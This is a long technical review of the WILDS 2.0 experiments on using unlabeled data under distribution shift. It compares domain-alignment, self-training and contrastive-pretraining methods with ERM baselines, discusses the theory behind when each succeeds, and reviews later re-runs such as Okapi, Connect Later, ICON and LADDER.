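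The bound for iWildCam is also generous because the control had cleaner data and longer training. The researchers left out photographs of unfamiliar species, which the self-training methods had to label anyway, and doubled the computing budget because the control needed twice as many passes over the data to converge. These differences may account for part of the 11.8 points.

The bound also doesn't apply to every method. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't use labels for the unlabeled data, so its gains aren't limited to what correct pseudo-labels would provide. Methods that use other information can exceed the bound too. In the WILDS 1.0 experiments, Group DRO reached 70.0% on CivilComments with the original labeled comments and their demographic labels, while fully-labeled ERM reached 69.4% with almost seven times as many labeled comments.

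### Small headroom on the text datasets

On FMoW and iWildCam, a useful method had room for a large gain, so a score level with ERM's is informative. Such a score is much less informative on the text datasets. A method that achieved 13% of the headroom, as Noisy Student did on FMoW, would gain about 0.4 points on CivilComments and 0.3 on Amazon. The standard error of Pseudo-Label's difference from ERM on CivilComments is 1.4 points, so a method that achieved half the headroom there would be hard to tell from one that had no effect.

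Small gains are even harder to detect on Amazon. If the reviewer at the 10th percentile has 75 reviews, the test-set average, the headroom of 2.2 points equals fewer than two additional correct reviews.

The results on text are therefore weak evidence against self-training and masked language modeling, and better evidence that the problem itself is hard. True labels for 1.55 million more comments raised average accuracy on CivilComments from 89.8% to 89.9% and left accuracy on the worst group about 20 points below the average. Sagawa and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that ERM can do badly on small groups even with a large labeled training set, and conclude that such shifts need other approaches.

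The researchers ran a second version of the Amazon control, with reviews by the extra reviewers, who do not appear in the test. This gave the model 2,927,841 additional labeled reviews, more than ten times as many as the 268,761 by the test reviewers. It did worse:

| Additional labeled reviews | Number | Average accuracy (%) | 10th-percentile accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 72.0 | 54.2 |
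| By the test reviewers | 268,761 | 73.6 | 56.4 |
| By extra reviewers | 2,927,841 | 73.1 | 54.7 |

Adding reviews by people outside the test set raised average accuracy by 1.1 points but hardly helped the reviewers for whom the model did worst. Reviews by the test reviewers helped more, perhaps because people differ in how they turn an opinion into a star rating. Two reviewers may praise a product in the same words, but one gives it four stars and the other five. A model can learn something about such habits from a person's other labeled reviews, but not from the text alone.

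This result also supports using the test reviewers' unlabeled reviews, rather than the much larger extra set, in the main comparison on Amazon. Self-training could have gained at most 0.5 points over ERM with the extra set, compared with 2.2 points with the test reviewers' reviews. The researchers ran no comparable test on the other datasets with several types of unlabeled data.

There is no such ceiling for the four datasets without hidden labels, which include Camelyon17, where the gains were largest.

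### ERM with and without augmentation

Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM without augmentation on the four datasets where they had used it, following the same tuning procedure. The standard errors in the table assume the same numbers of replicates as before.

| Dataset | ID, without | ID, with | OOD, without | OOD, with | OOD difference (its standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 85.8 | 90.6 | 70.8 | 82.0 | +11.2 (3.3) |
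| iWildCam | 46.7 | 47.0 | 30.6 | 32.2 | +1.6 (0.9) |
| FMoW | 59.3 | 60.6 | 33.7 | 34.8 | +1.1 (1.2) |
| PovertyMap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 (0.04) |

The scores without augmentation are also a check on the baseline. On Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW, they are within 1.5 points of ERM's scores in WILDS 1.0, even though the researchers used larger batches and retuned the learning rate.

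Sagawa and colleagues report that augmentation improved OOD performance on all three image-classification datasets. The averages did rise, but only the gain on Camelyon17 is more than two standard errors. Much of that gain probably comes from the random color changes, which resemble differences in staining. They may not explain all of it, because accuracy at the training hospitals also rose by 4.8 points.

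Augmentation without unlabeled data raised ERM's accuracy at the fifth hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%. SwAV added another 9.4 points, so augmentation accounts for more than half of its 20.6-point improvement. For Noisy Student, augmentation accounts for 11.2 of 15.9 points. But ERM's standard deviation between runs was 7.2 points without augmentation and 7.4 with it, so augmenting the labeled images does not by itself explain why Noisy Student and SwAV varied so much less.

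The choice of baseline also affects how useful unlabeled data appears. On the four datasets in the table, the methods with unlabeled data beat ERM with augmentation in 4 of 23 comparisons and ERM without augmentation in 11 of 23. On Camelyon17, for example, CORAL is 4.1 points behind ERM with augmentation and 7.1 points ahead of ERM without it. If only the methods with unlabeled data had used augmentation, CORAL's 7.1-point gain would have appeared to come from unlabeled data, even though augmentation alone gives ERM a larger gain.

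The comparison cannot show which part of the strong augmentation produced the gain on the tumor images. SwAV's pretraining also used its own distortions, including random crops and blurring, so part of its lead over ERM could come from those rather than from the test hospital's images. The small effects on iWildCam and FMoW apply only to the distortions those datasets shared with Camelyon17. PovertyMap had a separate set, so its result does not extend to the other datasets.

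## What theory says about when these methods fail

Theory may help explain the low scores, since coding errors are unlikely to have caused most of them. Researchers have proved that each kind of method works under certain conditions, which several WILDS datasets do not seem to meet.

### The bound behind domain-invariant training

Domain-invariant training goes back to a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues developed in papers of 2007 and 2010. It limits how badly a classifier can do on a target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for tasks with two classes. Without a term for the limited number of samples, it reads

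$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D + \lambda^*$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target examples that the classifier $h$ gets wrong. The divergence $D$ measures how far apart the domains are. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers of the type being trained, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

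To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with that smallest joint error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $D$, they disagree on the target at most $D$ more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 10% and a joint error of 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

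CORAL and DANN reduce the first term through the labeled loss and the second through the penalty. Training does not control $\lambda^*$, because measuring it requires target labels. Even if $\lambda^*$ starts small, it may not stay small, because it depends on the features the classifier receives, and the penalty changes those features.

### Alignment that makes the target harder

To show how much can go wrong, Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ is right on both domains, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.

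If the featurizer adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But class 1 is in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so a classifier's source and target error rates add up to 100%. A classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target example. Alignment reduced the divergence to 0 but raised $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1.

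Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of the bound in which the last term measures how differently the two domains label the same input. That term should be small for the raw tumor images, since the same tissue would get the same diagnosis at any hospital. But it can become large for the features if the featurizer gives normal tissue from one hospital the same features as tumor tissue from another.

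Trained networks show signs of the problem too. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier observation that the best achievable joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

A difference in class proportions makes the conflict unavoidable. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier assigns each class to the same share of examples in both. When the true shares differ, it must be wrong somewhere. Zhao and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the two errors:

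$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first distance compares the two domains' class proportions, and the second compares their features. The limit applies when the first is at least as large as the second. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods that align features and minimize source error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

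Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on three sets of digit images. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations, then declined slowly while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, because the sets have different proportions of each digit. Early stopping might avoid the decline, but on WILDS the stopping point was chosen using the validation domains, while the penalty aligned the features with a different domain.

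### A worked example with the tumor images

Class proportions differ greatly in Camelyon17, where tumor images make up half of the labeled data and an estimated 5% of the unlabeled data from the fifth hospital. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose DANN aligned the features perfectly and the classifier made no mistakes on the labeled images, half of which show tumor. It would then classify half of the unlabeled images as tumor too. Only 5% of the unlabeled images show tumor, so at least 45% would be normal images misclassified as tumor. That is at least 47% of the normal images (45/95). The test set is half tumor and half normal. If its images resembled the unlabeled images of the same class, the classifier could at best find every tumor and recognize 53% of the normal images, for an accuracy of about 76%.

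The formula from Zhao and colleagues gives a much weaker limit. The Jensen-Shannon distance between a 50/50 mix and a 5/95 mix is about 0.45, so by their formula the two errors must add up to at least 10%, compared with 45% in the direct calculation. They note that their limit may not be the tightest possible.

DANN scored 68.4% at the fifth hospital, below the 76% ceiling, and CORAL scored 77.9%, slightly above it. These scores don't test the calculation, which assumes exact alignment and no errors on the source. Real alignment is only approximate, and CORAL matches only means and covariances, with a penalty that can be weak. DANN's accuracy at the training hospitals was 86.9%, and if all its errors there were missed tumors, the ceiling would rise to about 83%. Still, the calculation shows that a penalty that worked exactly as intended could have left the model less accurate than ERM, which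 scored 82.0%.

Researchers could test this explanation by counting how often DANN predicts tumor on the unlabeled images. A rate near 50% would support it, and a rate near 5% would rule it out.

The explanation fits the other datasets less clearly. On Amazon, all groups of reviewers come from the same distribution, so there was little to align, and CORAL and DANN scored within a point of ERM. On iWildCam, the mix of animals differs between cameras, and CORAL scored clearly below ERM, but DANN did not. On PovertyMap, both methods did badly, but so did FixMatch, which has no alignment penalty.

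iWildCam's unlabeled photographs also include species that the labeled ones lack. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, warn about a similar case, in which one combination of class and background, such as waterbirds on water, is missing from the source. Adversarial alignment of the kind DANN uses can then match the missing group to the wrong source group. Their own method avoids this by estimating how common each group is in the target, but it assumes that images of a given class and background look the same in both domains. They give two hospitals as an example where this should hold. Differences in staining make it doubtful for Camelyon17.

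### When self-training can correct its own errors

Self-training can fail because the model trains on its own mistakes. On Camelyon17, ERM with augmentation was wrong on 18% of the test images. If a teacher mislabeled 18% of each class among the 600,030 unlabeled images, it would find about 24,600 of the 30,000 tumors but also label 102,600 normal images as tumor, so about four in five of its tumor labels would be wrong. A student that fitted these labels exactly would repeat every error.

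Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, work out when a student can do better than its teacher. The student is trained to fit the teacher's fixed labels and to give the same answer to neighboring images. Two images are neighbors if augmentation, plus a tiny further change, can turn both into the same image.

Their main assumption is expansion, which says that the images of a class are well connected. For class $i$, with distribution $P_i$, any small set $V$ of its images must have a neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ that is at least $c$ times as large:

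$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

They also assume separation, meaning that augmentation turns an image of one class into an image of another with at most a small probability $\mu$.

These assumptions let correct labels outvote wrong ones. Suppose the student copies the teacher's errors on some group of images. Because it must treat neighbors alike, it also gets the group's neighbors wrong, and most of those had correct labels. It would disagree with fewer of the teacher's labels if it corrected the group. The errors must be a minority for this to work, so Wei and colleagues require that the teacher mislabel less than a third of every class and that the expansion factor exceed 3. The student's error then satisfies

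$$\text{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $c$ is the expansion factor or 1 divided by the teacher's worst error rate on any class, whichever is smaller. If the teacher mislabels 20% of each class and the images expand fivefold, the student's error is at most 10% plus a small term for imperfect separation. If the teacher mislabels 30%, the guarantee is only about 26%. At a third it is no better than the teacher's own error.

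Expansion is hard to check on real data because it concerns all possible images of a class, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues therefore checked it on images generated by the BigGAN network. Other analyses make stronger assumptions. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes one that assumes a two-layer network and inputs from two bell-shaped distributions.

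Several WILDS results fit this theory. Noisy Student, which uses fixed labels from a trained teacher, is close to the procedure that Wei and colleagues analyze, and it was the most successful of the three self-training methods. The theory's condition applies to each class separately, so the average teacher error of 18% on Camelyon17 could meet it, depending on how the errors were split between tumor and normal images. The large number of false tumor labels does not by itself violate the condition. FixMatch and Pseudo-Label instead began labeling with an untrained network, whose labels were no better than chance.

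The theory also offers a reason the methods failed on wheat and molecules. Without augmentation, an image or a molecule has almost no neighbors, so training doesn't push the student to correct a wrong label. On iWildCam, the requirement that the teacher mislabel less than a third of each class fails for every species missing from the labeled photographs. The theory doesn't cover PovertyMap, because that dataset has no classes.

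FMoW and DomainNet are harder to explain. ERM's error of about 65% in FMoW's worst region means that it mislabeled more than a third of the images in at least some classes, but Noisy Student gained 3 points, perhaps with help from the familiar sites among the unlabeled images. On DomainNet, ERM mislabeled 64% of the sketches, and FixMatch beat it by 14.3 points. The conditions are sufficient for self-training to help but evidently not necessary, so they can't explain why FixMatch succeeded on sketches and failed on tumor images, where ERM had a much lower error.

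### How contrastive pretraining can work without alignment

Contrastive pretraining trains a network to give similar features to two augmented copies of the same image and different features to copies of different images. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) count SwAV among these methods in *Connect, Not Collapse*. They explain the success of these methods by connectivity, which is how often augmentation makes images from different groups look alike.

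In the simplest example, the images are sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies, and only the sketches have labels. A small crop of a clock photograph with its colors removed might look like part of a clock sketch or, less often, part of a butterfly photograph. Four numbers describe how strongly augmentation connects two images: $\rho$ if they share both class and domain, $\alpha$ if they share only the class, $\beta$ if they share only the domain, and $\gamma$ if they share neither.

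The best possible features for a simplified contrastive loss are combinations of four patterns. Each pattern has a strength that depends on the connections.

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |
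| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ |

A network with room for three features keeps the three strongest patterns. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both greater than $\gamma$, it drops the mixed pattern. A classifier trained on the sketches has to separate clocks from butterflies by the class pattern, which also works on photographs. If $\alpha$ is less than $\gamma$ but $\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$, the network drops the class pattern instead. The classifier can then separate the sketches only by the mixed pattern, which is reversed for photographs, so it gets every photograph wrong.

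In the good case, the network still separates sketches from photographs perfectly, but it stores class and domain in different features, and the classifier ignores the domain. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes, using a random model of the connections. They also construct a case where contrastive pretraining makes no errors on the target but ERM and DANN can each have an error rate of one third, because augmentation of the labeled images never reaches part of the target.

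They tested the method on four standard benchmarks without ImageNet weights. The table lists target accuracy in percent, using the better of two augmentation settings for ERM, DANN and SENTRY (a self-training method).

| Benchmark | ERM | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs of styles | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
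| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 75.4 |

Pretraining beat ERM on all four and did about as well as the best alternative or better. The features did not become domain-invariant. On DomainNet, a classifier identified an image's domain from SwAV's features with about 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN's.

To estimate connectivity, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart augmented images from two groups, such as clock photographs and clock sketches, and used its error rate as the measure. Groups that augmentation blurs together are harder to tell apart. They then fitted a formula to SwAV's results on the 12 DomainNet pairs:

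$$\text{target accuracy} \approx (\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9} \cdot (\beta/\gamma)^{2.7}$$

Accuracy here is each pair's gain over the worst pair with the same target. The two ratios accounted for 78% of the variation in SwAV's results, but only 21% on average for the methods without contrastive pretraining. With two fitted exponents and 12 data points, the good fit for SwAV could be partly luck, but the weaker fit for the other methods is some evidence that connectivity matters specifically for pretraining.

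An experiment on Living-17 gives stronger evidence because it changed the connections between domains. Shen and colleagues pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognize, which should connect the domains least. At all five subset sizes they tried, accuracy on the target was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

### Connectivity in the wildlife and tumor images

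SwAV raised accuracy a great deal on Camelyon17 and perhaps slightly on FMoW, but it scored below ERM on iWildCam and PovertyMap. Shen and colleagues suggest that connectivity might explain the failure on iWildCam. Qu and Xie (2024) measured connectivity on iWildCam and Camelyon17 in *Connect Later*, which proposes changing the augmentations used after pretraining. The table also includes Shen and colleagues' measurements on their own benchmarks, as fractions.

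| Dataset | Same class, other domain ($\alpha$) | Other class, same domain ($\beta$) | Both different ($\gamma$) | $\alpha/\gamma$ | $\beta/\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 0.274 | 0.329 | 0.251 | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| Living-17 | 0.366 | 0.214 | 0.196 | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 1.53 | 0.93 |

Camelyon17 meets both conditions, with ratios close to DomainNet's. iWildCam fails one because $\beta$ is slightly smaller than $\gamma$. Qu and Xie conclude that this is consistent with the weak effect of pretraining on iWildCam.

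This is weak support, because the difference between 0.071 and 0.076 is small and each number is an average over only 15 pairs of groups. The failed condition may not matter either, since Shen and colleagues cite later theoretical work that requires only that $\alpha$ be larger than $\gamma$, which is clearly true of iWildCam. Their formula also gives far more weight to $\alpha/\gamma$ than to $\beta/\gamma$. With the ratios in the table, it gives iWildCam a value about a hundred times higher than Camelyon17's, so it predicts that pretraining should help more on iWildCam. The formula was fitted to DomainNet alone and may not apply elsewhere, but here it ranks the two datasets in the wrong order.

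The classifier separated photographs of two species from one camera more easily than photographs of one species from two cameras. This is surprising because two species at one camera share a background, so they should be hard to tell apart after heavy cropping.

The theory's setting also differs from that of the WILDS experiments. In the theory, pretraining uses images from both the source and target domains, and every class is equally common in each domain. Sagawa and colleagues pretrained on unlabeled images from the fifth hospital, about 95% of them normal, and SwAV still had its greatest success there. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the largest gain over ERM, on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, also came from a network pretrained only on target images. Having images of the test domain may therefore matter more than the connections between domains. This would fit the results on iWildCam,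 whose unlabeled photographs come from cameras outside the test set, but not those on PovertyMap, where SwAV had images of the test countries.

Neither paper measured connectivity on FMoW or PovertyMap. On FMoW, SwAV's gain was so small that there may be little to explain. The theory does not apply directly to PovertyMap, because $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are defined in terms of classes and a wealth index has none. Researchers could divide the index into bands and measure how strongly SwAV's distortions connect equally wealthy places in different countries. If these connections were no stronger than those between rich and poor places, the distortions would be a likely cause of the failure.

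## Later re-runs and new methods on the same datasets

The theory above is an attempt to explain scores that one research group obtained with one type of network per dataset. Later researchers changed the network, the augmentation or the way a method uses unlabeled data, and some got higher scores. Not all of them trained on the unlabeled data that Sagawa and colleagues released, so a higher score does not always mean that those data helped.

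### Okapi: matching similar examples across domains

Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues (2022) responded to the WILDS 2.0 results in *Okapi*, arguing that the right method can use unlabeled data to improve on ERM. They chose to test their own method on iWildCam, PovertyMap and CivilComments because the original methods had done poorly there, and they used the released unlabeled data for all three.

Okapi borrows a technique called statistical matching from research on cause and effect. To estimate what a treatment does, a researcher can pair each treated patient with a similar untreated one and leave out patients who have no good counterpart. Okapi pairs examples from different domains in the same way, and compares them by the network's features. For wildlife photographs it works as follows:

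1. A small classifier estimates from a photograph's features which camera, or which group of cameras, took it. The estimated probability is the propensity score.
2. The method leaves out photographs whose score is close to 0 or 1, because they are likely to be outliers without a good counterpart elsewhere.
3. For each remaining photograph, it finds photographs from other cameras with a similar propensity score, and picks the *k* whose features are closest.
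4. Training pulls the photograph's features towards those of its matches.

The loss adds this last step to the usual labeled loss:

$$L = L_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \lVert z - z_m \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of one photograph, scaled to length 1, and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are those of its matches. If a photograph has no valid match, the second term is zero. Recomputing the features of the whole dataset after every update would be too slow, so Okapi looks for matches in a store of recent features from a slowly changing copy of the network.

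CORAL and DANN make the labeled and unlabeled examples look alike as groups, even if some examples have no counterpart in the other group. Okapi can skip such examples, which might help with the unfamiliar species on iWildCam, although its filter depends on how easy the camera is to recognize, not on the animal. Okapi also needs neither augmentation nor classes, so it can run on wealth prediction and text.

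### Why FixMatch beat ERM on the wildlife photographs

In the main results of Bartlett and colleagues, FixMatch scores 35.2 on iWildCam and ERM 33.3. In the original study by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM scored 32.2 and FixMatch 31.0. The difference comes from the network. The original study used a ResNet, and the new runs used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent design of similar size that also started from ImageNet weights. An appendix also gives results for the new code with a ResNet.

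| Method | Network | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | PovertyMap, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original study | ResNet | 47.0 | 32.2 (1.2) | 0.49 (0.06) |
| FixMatch, original study | ResNet | 46.3 | 31.0 (1.3) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| ERM, re-run | ResNet | 46.5 | 29.7 (1.0) | 0.53 (0.08) |
| FixMatch, re-run | ResNet | 43.0 | 25.5 (1.4) | 0.53 (0.08) |
| Okapi | ResNet | 46.1 | 27.8 (0.3) | 0.52 (0.07) |
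| ERM, re-run | ConvNeXt | 48.6 | 33.3 (0.3) | 0.53 (0.09) |
| FixMatch, re-run | ConvNeXt | 51.1 | 35.2 (0.7) | 0.34 (0.12) |
| Okapi | ConvNeXt | 50.6 | 36.1 (0.9) | 0.55 (0.10) |

(iWildCam scores are macro F1 over three runs. PovertyMap scores are the lower of the urban and rural correlations over the five divisions of the countries. Standard deviations are in brackets.)

With the ResNet, FixMatch scored 4.2 points below ERM on iWildCam and Okapi 1.9 points below. With ConvNeXt, FixMatch scored 1.9 points above ERM and Okapi 2.8 points above. All four differences are more than three standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. The 2021 finding therefore held for the kind of network used in 2021, but not for a newer one.

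Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture was crucial, but their experiments do not explain why. One possible reason is that ResNets use batch normalization, which can let labeled and unlabeled images affect each other, while ConvNeXt normalizes each image separately. On PovertyMap, however, FixMatch did much worse with ConvNeXt than with the ResNet, so normalization can't be the whole explanation.

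The training settings are another possible explanation. Bartlett and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for every model, while Sagawa and colleagues tried ten for each method. In the re-runs with a ResNet, ERM scored 2.5 points below its original result and FixMatch 5.5 points below, so the shared settings probably suited ConvNeXt better. The ResNet runs may therefore exaggerate how much the unlabeled data hurt. A separate learning-rate search might also have raised ERM's score with ConvNeXt and reduced the lead of the other two methods.

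With ConvNeXt, Okapi scores 0.9 points higher than FixMatch, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.7. The experiment is good evidence that unlabeled photographs can help on iWildCam, but weak evidence that matching is a better way to use them than pseudo-labeling.

A variant of Okapi that chose all its matches before training, using features from a finished ERM model, scored 31.7, below ERM's 33.3. Matches updated during training did better than these fixed ones, the opposite of what the original study found for pseudo-labels. The two results do not conflict directly, because a match is not a label, but the Okapi result makes it harder to argue that constantly updated training targets are harmful in general.

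### Smaller gains on wealth and comments

The PovertyMap re-runs also clarify how FixMatch worked on a task without classes, which the original paper left unclear. According to Bartlett and colleagues, this version has no confidence threshold and trains the model to predict similar wealth for the weakly and strongly augmented copies of an image.

On PovertyMap, FixMatch scored 0.19 below ERM in the original study. It matched ERM in the re-run with a ResNet and again scored 0.19 below it in the one with ConvNeXt. FixMatch's performance on this dataset therefore seems to depend on details of the setup, but it did not beat ERM in any version.

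Okapi's correlation was 0.55 with ConvNeXt and 0.52 with the ResNet, while ERM's was 0.53 with both. These differences are small next to standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.10. Comparing the methods within each division of the countries would be more precise, but the published averages don't allow this. When Bartlett and colleagues turned off the filtering by propensity score, Okapi's correlation was 0.54 and varied slightly more between divisions.

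On CivilComments, Bartlett and colleagues kept DistilBERT, the network used in the original study. Okapi reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 68.5% for their own ERM. They call this a significant margin, but with five runs each, the 1.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

Their ERM was also 1.9 points better than the original one on the same labeled comments, a larger change than adding 1.55 million unlabeled comments produced. They attribute the improvement partly to noisy model selection, since validation scores do not consistently agree with test scores. They also made every batch exactly half toxic, while the original code did so only on average.

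Okapi's 69.7% is close to the 69.4% of fully-labeled ERM, but that figure comes from the original code. A fully-labeled model trained with the newer code might also have scored higher, so Okapi may not have reached the upper bound.

### Augmentations designed for one shift

Researchers also studied how well ERM could do with better augmentation and no unlabeled data. In 2023, Gao, Sagawa, Koh and others proposed targeted augmentations, which imitate the particular way domains differ, unlike the generic distortions in WILDS 2.0.

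For the wildlife photographs, the targeted augmentation cuts the animal out of its picture and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species. The same zebra then appears in several places, so the model can't rely on the background to identify it. For the tumor images, the augmentation separates the colors into the contributions of the different stains and varies each at random, which matches the differences between hospitals more closely than a general color change does.

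Qu and Xie combined these augmentations with self-supervised pretraining in a method they call Connect Later. The network first learns from unlabeled images with generic distortions, as in SwAV, then trains on the labeled images with the targeted augmentation. They argue that pretraining separates the classes well within each domain but may connect the domains wrongly, and that a person who understands the shift can correct this afterwards. In their toy example, the combined method classifies every target example correctly, while ordinary training after pretraining gets them all wrong. Targeted augmentation alone can get two thirds of them wrong, because the altered labeled examples don't resemble most of the target data.

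The next table gives the scores in Qu and Xie's comparison, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | Camelyon17, OOD accuracy (%) | Released unlabeled data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 30.4 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 1.1 | None |
| SwAV pretraining, then ordinary training | 31.2 ± 0.6 | 91.4 ± 0.9 | Camelyon17 only |
| ERM with targeted augmentation | 36.1 ± 0.7 | 90.5 ± 0.4 | None |
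| ICON | 34.5 ± 1.4 | 93.8 ± 0.3 | Both |
| Connect Later | 36.9 ± 0.7 | 94.9 ± 0.4 | Camelyon17 only |

On the tumor images, SwAV pretraining reached 91.4% accuracy, the same as in the original study. Pretraining raised accuracy by 26.2 points without targeted augmentation and by 4.4 points with it, from 90.5% to 94.9%. Randomly varying the stains could therefore teach the network most of what it learned from 600,030 unlabeled images of the test hospital. The 4.4-point gain still cut the error rate almost in half, from 9.5% to 5.1%.

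The 26.2-point gain also depends on a weak baseline. ERM with the generic strong augmentation scored 82.0% in the original study, 17 points higher than ERM in this table.

Qu and Xie did not use the released unlabeled wildlife photographs, so their wildlife results don't show whether those photographs help. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet with SwAV. This pretraining added 0.8 points and targeted augmentation added 5.7, whether or not the two were combined. Targeted augmentation reached 36.1 without any unlabeled wildlife photographs, the same score as Okapi, which used 819,120 of them and a newer network.

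Even the 0.8 points are hard to interpret. Qu and Xie define ERM as training from random starting weights, but their ERM score of 30.4 is almost the same as the 30.6 that ERM without augmentation reached in the original study, where the network started from ImageNet weights. If their wildlife baseline also started from ImageNet weights, they compared two ways of pretraining on the same pictures.

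The table has two other problems. Its caption lists 15 runs for iWildCam, but according to the appendix, only Connect Later had 15 and the other methods had five. The paper also attributes Camelyon17 scores of 64.5% for DANN and 62.3% for CORAL to Sagawa and colleagues, who published scores of 68.4% and 77.9%. The lower scores make the newer methods look better, but they do not affect the comparison between Connect Later and ERM with the same augmentation.

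Qu and Xie also tested their method on two astronomy tasks outside WILDS. In one, a model trained on labeled objects that are mostly nearby and bright has to classify distant ones. Pretraining alone reached 67.8%, targeted augmentation alone 67.5%, and the two together 79.9%. Each added much more when combined with the other than it did alone, whereas on the tumor images their benefits partly overlapped.

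### ICON and changed class proportions

ICON, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closer to the original methods because it trains on labeled source data and unlabeled target data together. The classifier has to agree with the source labels and with clusters of similar target images. Self-training relies on the model's guesses about individual images, and ICON also uses these clusters. Yue and colleagues reported that ICON outperformed conventional adaptation methods on WILDS 2.0.

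In Qu and Xie's comparison, ICON reached 93.8% at the fifth hospital and 90.1% on held-out images from the three training hospitals. No other method in the comparison scored higher at the new hospital than at the training hospitals. On iWildCam, ICON scored 34.5, 2.3 points above the original ERM with strong augmentation but 1.6 below ERM with targeted augmentation.

In the same year, Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to test adaptation methods on domains whose class proportions also differ. They found that many methods perform poorly when the proportions change a lot, and proposed two corrections. The first samples the pseudo-labeled examples so that all classes appear equally often in training. The second adjusts the final classifier using an estimate of the class proportions in the target domain.

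This matters for Camelyon17, where tumor is far rarer in the unlabeled images than in the labeled ones. The first correction would address that mismatch. The second could do harm because the test images are half tumor, like the labeled ones, and a classifier adjusted to a mix with 5% tumor would predict tumor too rarely on them. The second correction would help a hospital that wanted to screen whole slides more than this test would suggest.

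### Scores that depend on the test images

WILDS 2.0 uses the test images only for scoring. Some recent methods also use them, without their labels, to adjust the model before it makes predictions.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, do this on FMoW and iWildCam. Their method, LADDER, learns one set of features for predicting the label and another that captures the style of a domain, such as the look of images from a certain year. It then trains a separate classifier for each source domain. At test time, it measures the distance $d_e$ between the style of the test images and the style of each source domain $e$, and gives the classifiers of the *K* closest domains the weights

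$$w_e = \frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over those *K* domains, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest ones dominate. The method leaves the classifiers unchanged and uses no separate unlabeled data.

On FMoW, LADDER's average accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 46.7% for ERM. Giving every year's classifier the same weight, which requires no test images, reached 49.7%, so the test images account for only about half a point of the 3.5-point gain. On worst-region accuracy, the measure that WILDS uses, LADDER scored 31.5% and ERM 30.7%. That difference is smaller than its standard error, and both scores are below the 34.8% that ERM reached in the original study.

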